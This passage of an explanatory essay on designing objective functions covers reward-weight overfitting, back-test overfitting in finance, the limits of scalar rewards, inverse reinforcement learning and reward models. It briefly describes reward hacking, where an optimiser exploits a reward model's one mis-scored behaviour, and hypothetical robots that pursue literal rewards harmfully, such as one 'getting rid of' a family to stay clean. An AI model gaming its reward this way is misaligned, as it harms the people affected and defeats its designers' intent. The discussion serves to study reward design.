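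The study also looked for overfitting to algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had overfitted, meaning that one of their earlier functions beat their final choice by a wide margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, switched from [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, to [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The larger numbers may explain the drop. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder for a neural network to learn.

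This test is lenient because an earlier function had to win with only one of the three algorithms, and the team ignored the algorithm each participant had chosen. The study also covers only one toy task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, some of whom qualified as experts by passing a course. A professional team has more time and experience, but it has many more than four numbers to set and usually no exact task metric to check them against.

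### Later tests with other tasks

No later study seems to have repeated the ranking experiment, but Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested the same idea on harder tasks, including Lunar Lander, in which a program lands a small spacecraft between two flags. They trained ten policies for every combination of 100 values of a reward weight and 100 values of an algorithm setting. The best weight on distance from the landing pad changed greatly with the algorithm's settings, the best weights on speed changed less, and the best weight on tilting hardly changed. So the best reward weights can depend on the algorithm outside the grid too, but how much they do varies from term to term.

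Dierkes and colleagues found that, on some tasks, engineers lose performance by tuning reward weights and algorithm settings separately. For a simulated humanoid that had to travel as far as possible, the score rose from 3,273 to 5,284 with only the reward weights tuned, to 4,881 with only the algorithm settings tuned, and to 6,033 with both tuned together. Joint tuning also did well on a robot arm wiping a table, but brought little or no extra benefit on two easier tasks.

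*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* used Hungry Thirsty again, this time asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions. Participants in the earlier study had written many of these functions. Without help, the practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

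The practitioners did much better, at 93%, when they also saw an alignment score. Like the one Ma and colleagues used for Gran Turismo, this score compares how the reward function and a judge rank pairs of trajectories. In the first section's example, arriving earns +10, crashing −50 and staying parked 0. A judge would rather park than accept a 10% chance of crashing, but the reward function ranks the risky drive higher. It gets the other five comparisons right, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

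In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting all eight weights for Lunar Lander. All could see the return their weights gave to each recorded landing, and six also saw the alignment score. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it. The spread in the second group implies that one of its five members succeeded almost completely and the other four failed. With such small groups, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but the participants had master's degrees or doctorates and had each adjusted their weights about 50 times.

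An alignment score covers only the trajectories that someone has compared, so it can miss a fault that appears on a different road. It also doesn't show whether an algorithm will learn successfully from the reward function.

### The best of many worthless strategies

In finance, the usual form of overfitting comes from choosing the best of many back-tests. Suppose a trading strategy has no skill at all, so its true Sharpe ratio is 0. Over one year its measured Sharpe ratio will still differ from 0 by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1. A trader who tests one such strategy will probably see nothing special. A trader who tests N of them and keeps the best should expect to see a Sharpe ratio of about

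(1 − g) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) use this formula in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* to show how easily back-tests mislead. Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and g is a constant of about 0.577. For a back-test lasting y years, they divide the result by √y.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
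|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Splitting money equally among 74 large companies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.66 in the test described earlier. The best of ten worthless strategies would be expected to beat that over five years.

With five years of data, a trader who tries 45 independent strategies should expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. The 2017 search for the best γ_trade also began with 45 back-tests on about five years of data. But portfolios with similar values of γ_trade make many of the same trades, so those 45 back-tests amount to far fewer independent trials.

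Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. They tried 8,800 combinations. The best rule was to buy on the 11th business day of each month and hold for four days, which gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search gave less than a 1% probability that the rule was worthless, even though random prices have no pattern to find. The ratio is about what the formula predicts for 100 independent trials rather than 8,800, probably because many of the rules overlap.

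An overfitted strategy can lose money on average, rather than just earning nothing. If strategies' results tend to reverse after a good run, the strategy with the best back-test is likely to be one whose results are about to fall. In simulations with this property, a higher Sharpe ratio in the back-test went with a lower one afterwards. Simulations can't establish how often this happens in real markets.

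### Raising the bar

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a remedy. Instead of asking whether a Sharpe ratio is above zero, an investor asks whether it is above SR₀, the level that the best of N worthless strategies would reach. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²))

SR is the measured daily Sharpe ratio, T is the number of days, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The usual standard is 95%. The denominator adjusts for returns that aren't normally distributed. For example, a strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally loses a lot has negative skew, which makes its Sharpe ratio less convincing.

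*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded all 545 trials its researchers ran and tested their strategies on 139 days of trading. This put the threshold, SR₀, at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 annualized, far above what any of the strategies achieved. Counting all 545 trials is strict, because most of them measured something other than a Sharpe ratio.

The answer also depends on how much the Sharpe ratios of the tried strategies vary. Bailey and López de Prado (2021) write in *Finance Is Not Excused* that a Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years falls short of the 95% standard after as few as three independent trials. That figure requires the ratios to vary considerably more than they would by luck alone. If they differ only by luck, as *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* assumes, it takes nine or ten trials. Either number is small compared with the thousands of back-tests a manager can run in an hour.

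Many investment professionals cut every back-tested Sharpe ratio in half. Bailey and López de Prado say this has no scientific basis. According to *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022), Harvey and Liu found that very high Sharpe ratios need only a small cut, while low ones need a large cut because they are more likely to be luck.

All these corrections need an honest count of trials, and Bailey and colleagues say that researchers almost never report one.

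### From back-test to real money

The best evidence on how far real results fall short of test results comes from exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Many follow an index that someone designed shortly before the launch, using historical data. Bailey and López de Prado cite a 2015 comparison of all such funds launched in the US from 1993 to 2014. On average, their strategies beat the market by about 5% a year before launch, mostly in simulation, and roughly matched it afterwards.

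Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. A company may launch a fund when its kind of share has just done well, and other investors may copy a strategy until it stops working. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. It also covers whole strategies, so it can't show how much of the loss came from tuning the weights of an objective. It does show that investors shouldn't expect the back-tested gain.

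Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang re-examined 452 published patterns that were supposed to predict share prices. After they reduced the influence of the smallest companies, 65% of the patterns failed an ordinary test of statistical significance, and 82% failed a stricter one that partly allows for multiple trials. They used historical data and did not test the patterns with real money. The results suggest that many of the patterns were never reliable, at least among larger companies, which would leave little for later investors to copy.

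Waiting for more data is rarely practical, because it can take decades and markets may change several times in the meantime. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before an investor can be 99.9% confident that its performance isn't luck.

### Checks on a fitted objective

The most direct check is to set aside some data or scenarios during tuning and test the finished objective on them. Boyd and colleagues did this in the yearly tuning described earlier. In Hungry Thirsty, 16 participants' reward functions failed when food and water were in opposite corners, and a test with that layout would have revealed the failures.

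A held-out test becomes less reliable each time a designer uses it. *FAQs on backtest overfitting* notes that if a test wrongly passes a bad strategy one time in 20, a trader who tries 20 bad strategies should expect one to pass. Many researchers also know in advance what happened in the years they set aside. The finance researchers Leinweber and Sisk avoided this by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results over the following six months. Developers of driving software can record or simulate new test scenes whenever they want, but investors have to wait for new prices.

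Another check is to change the weights slightly. Boyd and colleagues say a manager should at least raise and lower each parameter by about 20%, rerunning the back-test after each change. With ten parameters this takes 20 back-tests, or about two minutes for a year of trading in their 74 stocks. If a trading-cost weight of 2.1 works well but 1.9 and 2.3 work poorly, they consider the method very unlikely to work in practice. Real trading costs wouldn't explain such a narrow peak in performance, so it probably reflects a few lucky trades.

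Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because all the nearby settings are tested on the same history. If cheap shares did well throughout the back-test, every setting that favours them will look good. The check also takes a lot of computation in reinforcement learning, where each change needs new training runs. It may still be worth doing, because Dierkes and colleagues found that some reward weights work over a range and then fail abruptly at its edge.

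A stress test makes conditions harder than the ones used for tuning. Boyd and colleagues suggest altering historical data to give lower gains or higher costs. A designer can also change the training algorithm or the simulation software. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested each reward function with three algorithms and a range of settings, so that the result wouldn't depend on a lucky match with one of them. For back-tests, *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can have a materially different Sharpe ratio in different simulation software, even if it passes every correction for multiple trials. These tests only cover difficulties someone thought to include.

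Booth and colleagues, like Knox and colleagues, recommend keeping the reward function that defines the task separate from the one tuned to help learning, which lets a team report the score on each. Dierkes and colleagues kept the two separate and never trained directly on the task metric. They also tried subtracting the variation between attempts from the average score, to favour policies that perform consistently. For the humanoid, this reduced the variation from 12% of the average to 1% without reducing the distance travelled.

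The separation is harder when the task metric is the designer's own opinion of the behaviour, and the number of trials is then also unclear. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) describes a similar problem in finance, where it is hard to know which of an analyst's looks at the data should count as tests. An engineer who watches 20 recorded drives and changes a weight after three of them has fitted the objective to those recordings, but no formula gives the number of trials to count.

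## Are objective functions too simple to capture what people want?

When an objective fails on a new road or in a new market, its designer can adjust it. Some practitioners doubt that adjusting can ever be enough, because what people want seems too complicated for any formula. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. How good an outcome is depends on many features of it, and on the situation.
2. A written objective has a few terms, and their weights stay the same in every situation.
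3. So in some situation, the objective gives the worse outcome a higher score.
4. So an objective can only approximate results that people already wanted.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, makes this case for driving in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). A car can brake early and gently or late and hard, and people's preference between the two depends on the speed and the situation. Elluswamy says that "you can't write it in code, at least not very well". Another example is a puddle on a two-way road. Driving around it means entering the oncoming lane, which is usually a bad idea but is sensible if the road ahead is visibly clear. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy calls this a "tiny trolley problem" that can't be solved with separate rules about puddles and lanes.

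Bacoyannis and colleagues at JPMorgan write that the value of a trading outcome has several dimensions, which are "often incommensurable", meaning they have no common scale. Glukhov (2022), a member of that team writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Reward is not enough* that real-world rewards are "always multi-dimensional and the objectives are often in conflict".

The first two steps don't fully support the third. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible outcomes, but a weighted sum of those features has only ten weights. Leaving a feature out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Ten weights can still rank the outcomes well if each feature matters about the same amount regardless of the others. They fail when features interact, as the puddle and the oncoming lane do.

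Even then, a better choice of terms may help. Suppose an objective gives a penalty of 1 for driving through a puddle and 5 for entering the oncoming lane. The car will drive through every puddle, however clear the road. Suppose instead that the lane penalty is the chance of a head-on collision multiplied by 1 million. On a straight, empty road the chance might be one in 10 million, so the penalty is 0.1 and the car goes around the puddle. On a blind bend it might be one in 10,000, so the penalty is 100 and the car drives through. The weights are the same in both cases. The difficult part is now estimating the chance of a collision, which depends on traffic rather than on what people want.

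The fourth step is weaker. In the earlier example of one risky asset, a risk aversion of 1.04 only restated the investor's wish to hold 60% in stocks. But with 74 stocks, one volatility target helped determine 74 positions every day, which nobody had in mind beforehand. Likewise, AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win without knowing which moves would achieve that. An objective can therefore extend people's judgement from cases they have considered to cases they have not, although its mistakes in the new cases may go unnoticed.

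People who call objective functions too simple may mean that no function could rank outcomes as people do, or only that nobody can write down such a function. The first claim is much stronger, and the two need different evidence.

### Three driving terms that resist definition

Knox and colleagues tried to write three terms of a driving objective and ran into trouble with each.

They considered measuring progress by the share of the route covered. A car that always stops halfway then averages 0.5, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. The designer can fix this by giving a halfway drop-off a value h below 0.5, so that the first car averages h and the second still averages 0.5.

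But the right h depends on the passenger. Someone going to a drug store may need urgent medicine or may want a snack, and the car is unlikely to have that information. Knox and colleagues suggest letting passengers indicate that reaching their destination is especially important. A function can easily handle this case if it gets that information as an input.

The designer could set the second term, obeying the law, equal to the penalties for breaking it. But there is no obvious way to put fines, lost time and prison on one scale, and the penalties leave out the harm to other people and the burden on the legal system. If the designer adds these, the objective may double-count some that are already in the collision term. Someone would also have to encode the traffic laws and penalties of every region.

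It isn't clear how to measure passenger experience. The car could ask for a rating after each ride, but self-reports are biased, and constant surveys are annoying. Knox and colleagues wonder if it would be better to record whether passengers use the service again, but a frightened passenger may come back because the service is cheap.

Adding up the terms of a reward function may be wrong even when the terms themselves are good. Suppose a trip counts as a success only if the car arrives and has no collision. A car that arrives after a collision should then score zero, and so should a car that stays parked and has no collision. A weighted sum can meet both requirements only if both weights are zero, but then a successful trip also scores zero. Multiplying the two terms solves this problem, and CaRL's simple driving reward multiplies its factors.

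These difficulties support the claim that good objectives are hard to write, but they don't show that a suitable function is impossible, because in each case Knox and colleagues lacked a fact, a measurement or a way to weigh one outcome against another.

### When a suitable function must exist

If someone can rank a finite list of outcomes from worst to best, numbering the list gives a function that matches the ranking. Real choices also involve chance, so the function has to rank gambles too. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists if the person's preferences meet four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains these conditions with examples about fruit and chocolate.

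| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | Can compare a late arrival with a rough ride |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not go in circles | Prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, so prefers apples to chocolate |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one does not change which is better | Prefers apples to bananas, so prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to one for a banana or chocolate |
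| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Some chance of crashing makes driving exactly as good as staying parked |

A person whose preferences meet all four conditions has a utility function, and always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The conditions also let us find the utilities by running the earlier break-even calculation backwards. If staying parked scores 0 and arriving scores 10, someone who would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of crashing must score the crash at about −10 million.

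Not everyone's preferences meet the conditions. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that virtues such as justice and mercy may be impossible to compare, which would break completeness. Fairness can break independence. Suppose a taxi dispatcher has one car and two customers with equal claims to it. If sending the car to either customer is equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking one, but many dispatchers would prefer the coin. A designer can restore independence by treating "chosen fairly" as part of the outcome, but this makes the list of outcomes longer.

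### What a step-by-step reward can miss

Unlike a utility function, a reward function scores single steps. Most reward functions are also Markov, meaning they depend only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines three ways to describe a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that there are some tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

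For example, suppose a care robot should give a patient exactly one pill a day, in either the morning or the evening, but its state does not record whether it has already given that day's pill. The designer can set four rewards, one each for giving and skipping the pill in the morning and in the evening.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Give, then skip | yes | morning give + evening skip |
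| Skip, then give | yes | morning skip + evening give |
| Give both times | no | morning give + evening give |
| Skip both times | no | morning skip + evening skip |

Whatever rewards the designer chooses, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both of the unacceptable ones.

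Abel and colleagues use a milder example, also with four policies, three of which are acceptable. Any reward function that gives those three the same score gives the fourth that score too. But if the designer lets the three have different scores, all of them can score above the fourth.

They also give efficient algorithms that take a task and a finite environment and either construct a suitable reward function or report that none exists. To use them, a designer must describe the task and the environment completely, which nobody can do for city driving. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives similar tests for tasks with several objectives, tasks where the attitude to risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what a policy could do as well as what it does.

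The pill problem can be solved by having the robot's state record whether it has given the pill, because the reward can then penalise a second one. Bowling and colleagues generalise this by defining the reward for each step as how much that step changes the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the four conditions are sufficient for a reward function that can depend on the past.

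Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition for a Markov reward. Putting the same first step before two courses of events may shrink the difference in how good they are, or leave it unchanged, but may not reverse it. The discount factor is the amount of shrinking, and Bowling and colleagues let it vary from step to step. The pill task breaks this condition when the robot has no memory, because giving the evening pill is better than skipping it only if the robot gave no pill that morning.

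The strong version of the simplicity argument is therefore wrong for anyone whose preferences meet the four conditions, as long as the reward can depend on enough of the past. But the proof doesn't make the function easy to write. A task with only 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible histories, and each could have its own utility.

### Is reward enough?

Researchers have also argued about how much a single reward can explain. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further and proposes that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one example, a kitchen robot is rewarded for cleanliness. To do well, it would have to recognise dirty dishes, remember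 where things go, and persuade children to make less mess.

Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the dishes, the pets and the family. Its designer would have to add constraints to prevent this, and recheck them whenever the household got a parakeet or a toddler. Glukhov accepts that these constraints could go into the reward function, but objects that a person has to put them there, so the intelligence does not come from the reward alone.

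Glukhov also calls it absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Simulation weakens this point, because mistakes there hurt nobody. Driving policies do learn to avoid collisions in simulation, though someone still had to include a penalty for collisions.

Vamplew and colleagues answered Silver and colleagues with *Scalar reward is not enough*, which favours a separate reward for each objective. Bowling and colleagues instead worked out the conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds.

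Much of this dispute arises because the two sides address different questions. Silver and colleagues describe what a machine might learn if it maximised a suitable reward in a rich environment, while Glukhov mostly asks where that reward would come from. A single number could be enough in principle even if no designer could specify it. Glukhov's kitchen example is good evidence that designers can't specify it, but not that a single number is inadequate.

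### Rules outside the formula

Designers can leave some requirements out of the sum and enforce them separately. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such system for its driverless taxis. Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties, and on the road a separate program checks every path the software proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this program tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

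Tesla instead uses one neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says that such systems, without further safeguards, do not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. Axios points out that stricter standards would favour Waymo over newer rivals. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the separate check contributes.

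Fixed rules work well when people would accept almost no exceptions, but not for the puddle, because a car that may never enter the oncoming lane will also wait forever behind a broken-down truck. Each exception needs another rule. Bacoyannis and colleagues say that traditional trading programs often contain tens of thousands of lines of hand-written code, with layers of adjustments for special cases. Glukhov warns that overly tight constraints will determine most of what a program does, whatever its reward.

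A ranking of rules has a similar limit. If reducing the risk of a crash by any amount always takes priority over saving time, the car should never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Such a ranking breaks continuity (see the table above), since no chance of a crash would be small enough to accept. People accept small risks to get to work, so a strict ranking doesn't describe what they want either. The buckets in Gu and colleagues' planner avoid this problem by treating small differences in safety as ties.

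### Separate objectives and a common price

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate during training and produces a set of policies for someone to choose from later. Knox and colleagues think this could suit driving because some weights change over time. For example, if the price of fuel doubles, the operator can double the weight on fuel and pick a different policy without retraining.

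Seeing the objectives separately can also reveal options that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose three ways of driving get these scores out of 10:

| | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced style always scores 4, and one of the other two styles always scores at least 5. A passenger who looks at the table might still choose the balanced style, but a designer who only adjusts weights would never find it.

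But a car can't show its passenger a table several times a second, so someone has to give it a rule for choosing. One such rule is to take the style whose lower score is highest, which here is the balanced one. That rule is also an objective function, though not a weighted sum.

Another answer is to measure everything in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest for crash penalties. Their objective would be the expected change in net profit for everyone the drive affects, with non-monetary outcomes priced by what people would pay for them. Knox and colleagues were surprised that some of these prices are fairly easy to get. The 2020 US figure of $11.6 million per statistical life puts a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. If a passenger would pay $20 an hour to save time, a detour that removes this risk is worth taking if it adds less than about 35 minutes.

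These prices are still weights that people had to choose. But economists can estimate them from many other decisions, so they don't depend on one learning algorithm or test track, as weights do when an engineer adjusts them by watching a car. The prices can be unfair, however. Wealthy people can usually pay more to save a minute, so an objective based on willingness to pay may give their time more weight than other people's. Using one value of life for everybody avoids this problem for deaths, but not for delays.

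Small harms can also be difficult to price. Abel and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found it hard to put a dollar figure on a household robot "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". Governments already convert between lives and minutes, so pricing the outcomes of a drive answers the objection that the two have no common unit, but many prices still have to be found.

### Networks with no list of terms

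A neural network can score behaviour without a person first choosing the terms of an objective function. Waymo trains a model called the Critic to detect bad driving in simulation and on the road. It evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable the braking feels. Waymo uses it both in reinforcement learning and to find problems in recorded drives. A network like this can in principle learn that late braking matters more at some speeds than others, which was Elluswamy's example of something too hard to write in code.

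Tesla's approach still depends on objectives. Elluswamy describes training the network to find the actions that a human driver took or that "optimized the reward", and suggests reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the car must avoid collisions for a very long time. Elluswamy is therefore arguing mainly against hand-written cost functions that try to cover every situation.

Knox and colleagues agree that neural networks could remove the need to choose a list of terms, but see no obvious way to check the result. Testing whether a learned reward function is right would require knowing the true one, and nobody knows it for driving. They consider it unacceptable to trust a learned function blindly when lives depend on it. People can still compare its scores with their own judgement of particular outcomes, such as a crash or a car that stays parked. But a more complex objective learned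 by a network is also harder to inspect for what it leaves out.

### A wrong formula that chooses well

An objective can misdescribe what people want and still lead to good choices. Markowitz's portfolio formula, which subtracts a penalty for variance from the expected gain, is probably the best-studied case. It is nearly the same as giving each gain R a utility of

R − γR²

The formula's value rises until R reaches 1/(2γ) and then falls, so beyond that point it ranks a larger gain below a smaller one, which no investor would do. Boyd and colleagues accept the criticism "taken at face value", but note that Levy and Markowitz argued in 1979 that the formula is a very good approximation to maximising expected utility.

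The reason is clearest for the growth-maximising investor described earlier, whose correct utility is log(1 + R) and whose approximate utility uses γ = 1/2.

| Gain or loss | Correct utility | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | −0.357 | −0.345 |
| −10% | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| +10% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| +30% | 0.262 | 0.255 |
| +100% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +200% | 1.099 | 0.000 |

The two columns are nearly equal for ordinary gains and losses. Under the approximation, tripling the investor's money is no better than gaining nothing, but a diversified portfolio of shares almost never triples in a year.

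Suppose the investor can borrow without interest and buy a fund that either rises 25% or falls 15% each year, with equal probability. The investor maximizes the correct utility by putting 133% of their wealth into the fund, while Markowitz's formula gives 125%. Following the formula reduces long-run growth by only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year.

A more sensible utility function can also lead to the same choices. Boyd and colleagues point out that if gains follow a normal distribution, Markowitz's formula ranks portfolios exactly as an exponential utility function does, and exponential utility always rises with wealth. They also report that a more elaborate method, which allows for lopsided distributions and extreme events, did no better on practical problems.

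Errors in the forecasts matter far more than errors in the utility function. The textbook chapter *Utility based portfolios* says that better approximations to an investor's utility may bring no practical benefit, because errors in the estimated gains and risks are about ten times as large as the possible improvement. An investor with limited time should probably spend it on the forecasts.

The driving rewards that score a crash above a parked car have a more serious fault than Markowitz's formula, because any car can crash or park. Markowitz's formula goes badly wrong only when very large gains are possible. For example, a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of multiplying an investor's wealth by ten has a correct utility of 0.023, so the investor should take it. Markowitz's formula gives the ticket −0.31, which is worse than the 0 for refusing it. Ordinary shares rarely offer such bets,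 but start-ups and some options do, so an investor who buys those has a good reason to use a different objective.

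## Can the objective be learned or searched for instead?

Fitting an objective by hand takes many rounds, so researchers have tried to shorten the work. Some infer the reward function from what people do or prefer. Others treat a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer meant. Still others have a language model write and revise the reward function.

### Working backwards from behaviour

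Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that scores best under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses examples of behaviour, such as recordings of skilled drivers, to search for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best choice, or close to it. Baidu's method of tuning a planner on recorded drives is a type of inverse reinforcement learning.

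People don't always pick their best option, so a common version assumes only that they choose better trajectories more often:

P(τ) ∝ exp(w · φ(τ))

Here φ(τ) lists the features of a trajectory, such as its length and cost, and w lists their weights. The return is w · φ(τ). The program searches for the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

Suppose a commuter can pay a $3 toll or take a free road that is 10 minutes slower, and pays the toll nine days out of ten. Under this formula, odds of nine to one mean the toll road's return is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. So 10 times the weight on a minute, minus 3 times the weight on a dollar, must equal 2.2. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, including these two.

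| Weight on a minute | Weight on a dollar | Implied value of an hour | Pays a $3 toll | Pays a $10 toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | $150 | 90% of days | 82% of days |
| 0.52 | 1 | $31 | 90% of days | 1% of days |

Both fit the recorded behaviour equally well, but they make opposite predictions if the toll rises to $10.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that rewards every action equally makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the program observed. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. And two functions may imply the same behaviour in every recorded situation but different behaviour elsewhere, as with the toll. The formula above doesn't avoid the third problem, but it avoids the first two by using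 how often the commuter picks each road, provided it correctly describes how people make mistakes.

This ambiguity is often harmless. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a program that only needs a good policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. While the toll stays at $3, it doesn't matter which row of the table is right. When conditions change, more varied data can help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that different data sources may rule out different candidates, and here a few weeks of observations at other tolls would be enough.

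A more serious weakness is that the program treats systematic mistakes as preferences. If the commuter wrongly believes that the free road is 20 minutes slower, the program will overestimate the value of their time. The method also needs somebody who can do the task, and no person can demonstrate how a four-legged robot should trot.

### Learning from comparisons

People who can't demonstrate a trot can still say which of two videos shows the better one. A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that learns to score behaviour from many such choices. Most developers train it with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r is the score:

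P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If video A scores 2 and video B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising answer moves the scores further than an expected one.

Language model developers use this method widely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, often with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

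The formula converts agreement between people into distance between scores, which can mislead. Nearly everyone would rather arrive a minute early than a minute late, and nearly everyone would rather arrive late than crash. Because both choices are almost unanimous, both score gaps come out large, and the answers don't show that the crash is vastly worse than the delay. To show that, raters would have to compare risks, such as a minute's delay against a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. A driving reward depends heavily on the sizes of these gaps, as the earlier break-even calculations showed.

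A reward model can also have a very small average error and still produce a bad policy. Suppose a model scores 999 out of 1,000 possible behaviours perfectly, and none of them is worth more than 10. It gives the remaining behaviour a score of 20, but the true value is −50. The average error is only 0.07 because every behaviour counts equally, yet an optimiser will choose the one the model got wrong because it has the highest score. Reward hacking can arise this way in language models too.

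Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. Because people's true reward function is unknown, they used reward models in its place. They trained ten on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and each model in turn served as the true reward function for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several answers, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, which optimised harder. Policies trained on models with similar accuracy sometimes differed considerably in quality. Random flips probably do less harm than real human errors, which tend to be biased in the same direction.

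Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train a language model slowly if its scores are too close together. Suppose the scores can range from −1 to 1, but all the answers the language model currently tends to write score between 0.500 and 0.501, in exactly the right order. A better answer then scores barely higher than a worse one, so training makes little progress. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in these scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

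A reward model may separate one language model's answers well and another's poorly, so the best reward model depends on the language model it trains. Booth and colleagues similarly found in their food-and-water task that how well a hand-written reward worked depended on the learning algorithm. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a learned reward model could train a better policy than the true reward if it separated the answers more clearly. A team that learns its reward function therefore still has to train a policy and look at what it does.

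### A written reward as evidence

Suppose an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and it works. But she never thought about lava, so the function has no penalty for it, and when the robot encounters lava, it drives straight through.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that a robot shouldn't take its reward function literally. Alice chose a reward function that worked on her test maps, so it is evidence about what she wants on maps like those. The robot should infer which true reward functions would have led her to write it. The paper compares this inference to ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

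In their model, the probability that a designer with true weights w* writes the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the tested settings)

The number β measures how reliable the designer is. When β is zero, the designer chooses weights at random, and when it is very high, the designer almost always chooses the best ones.

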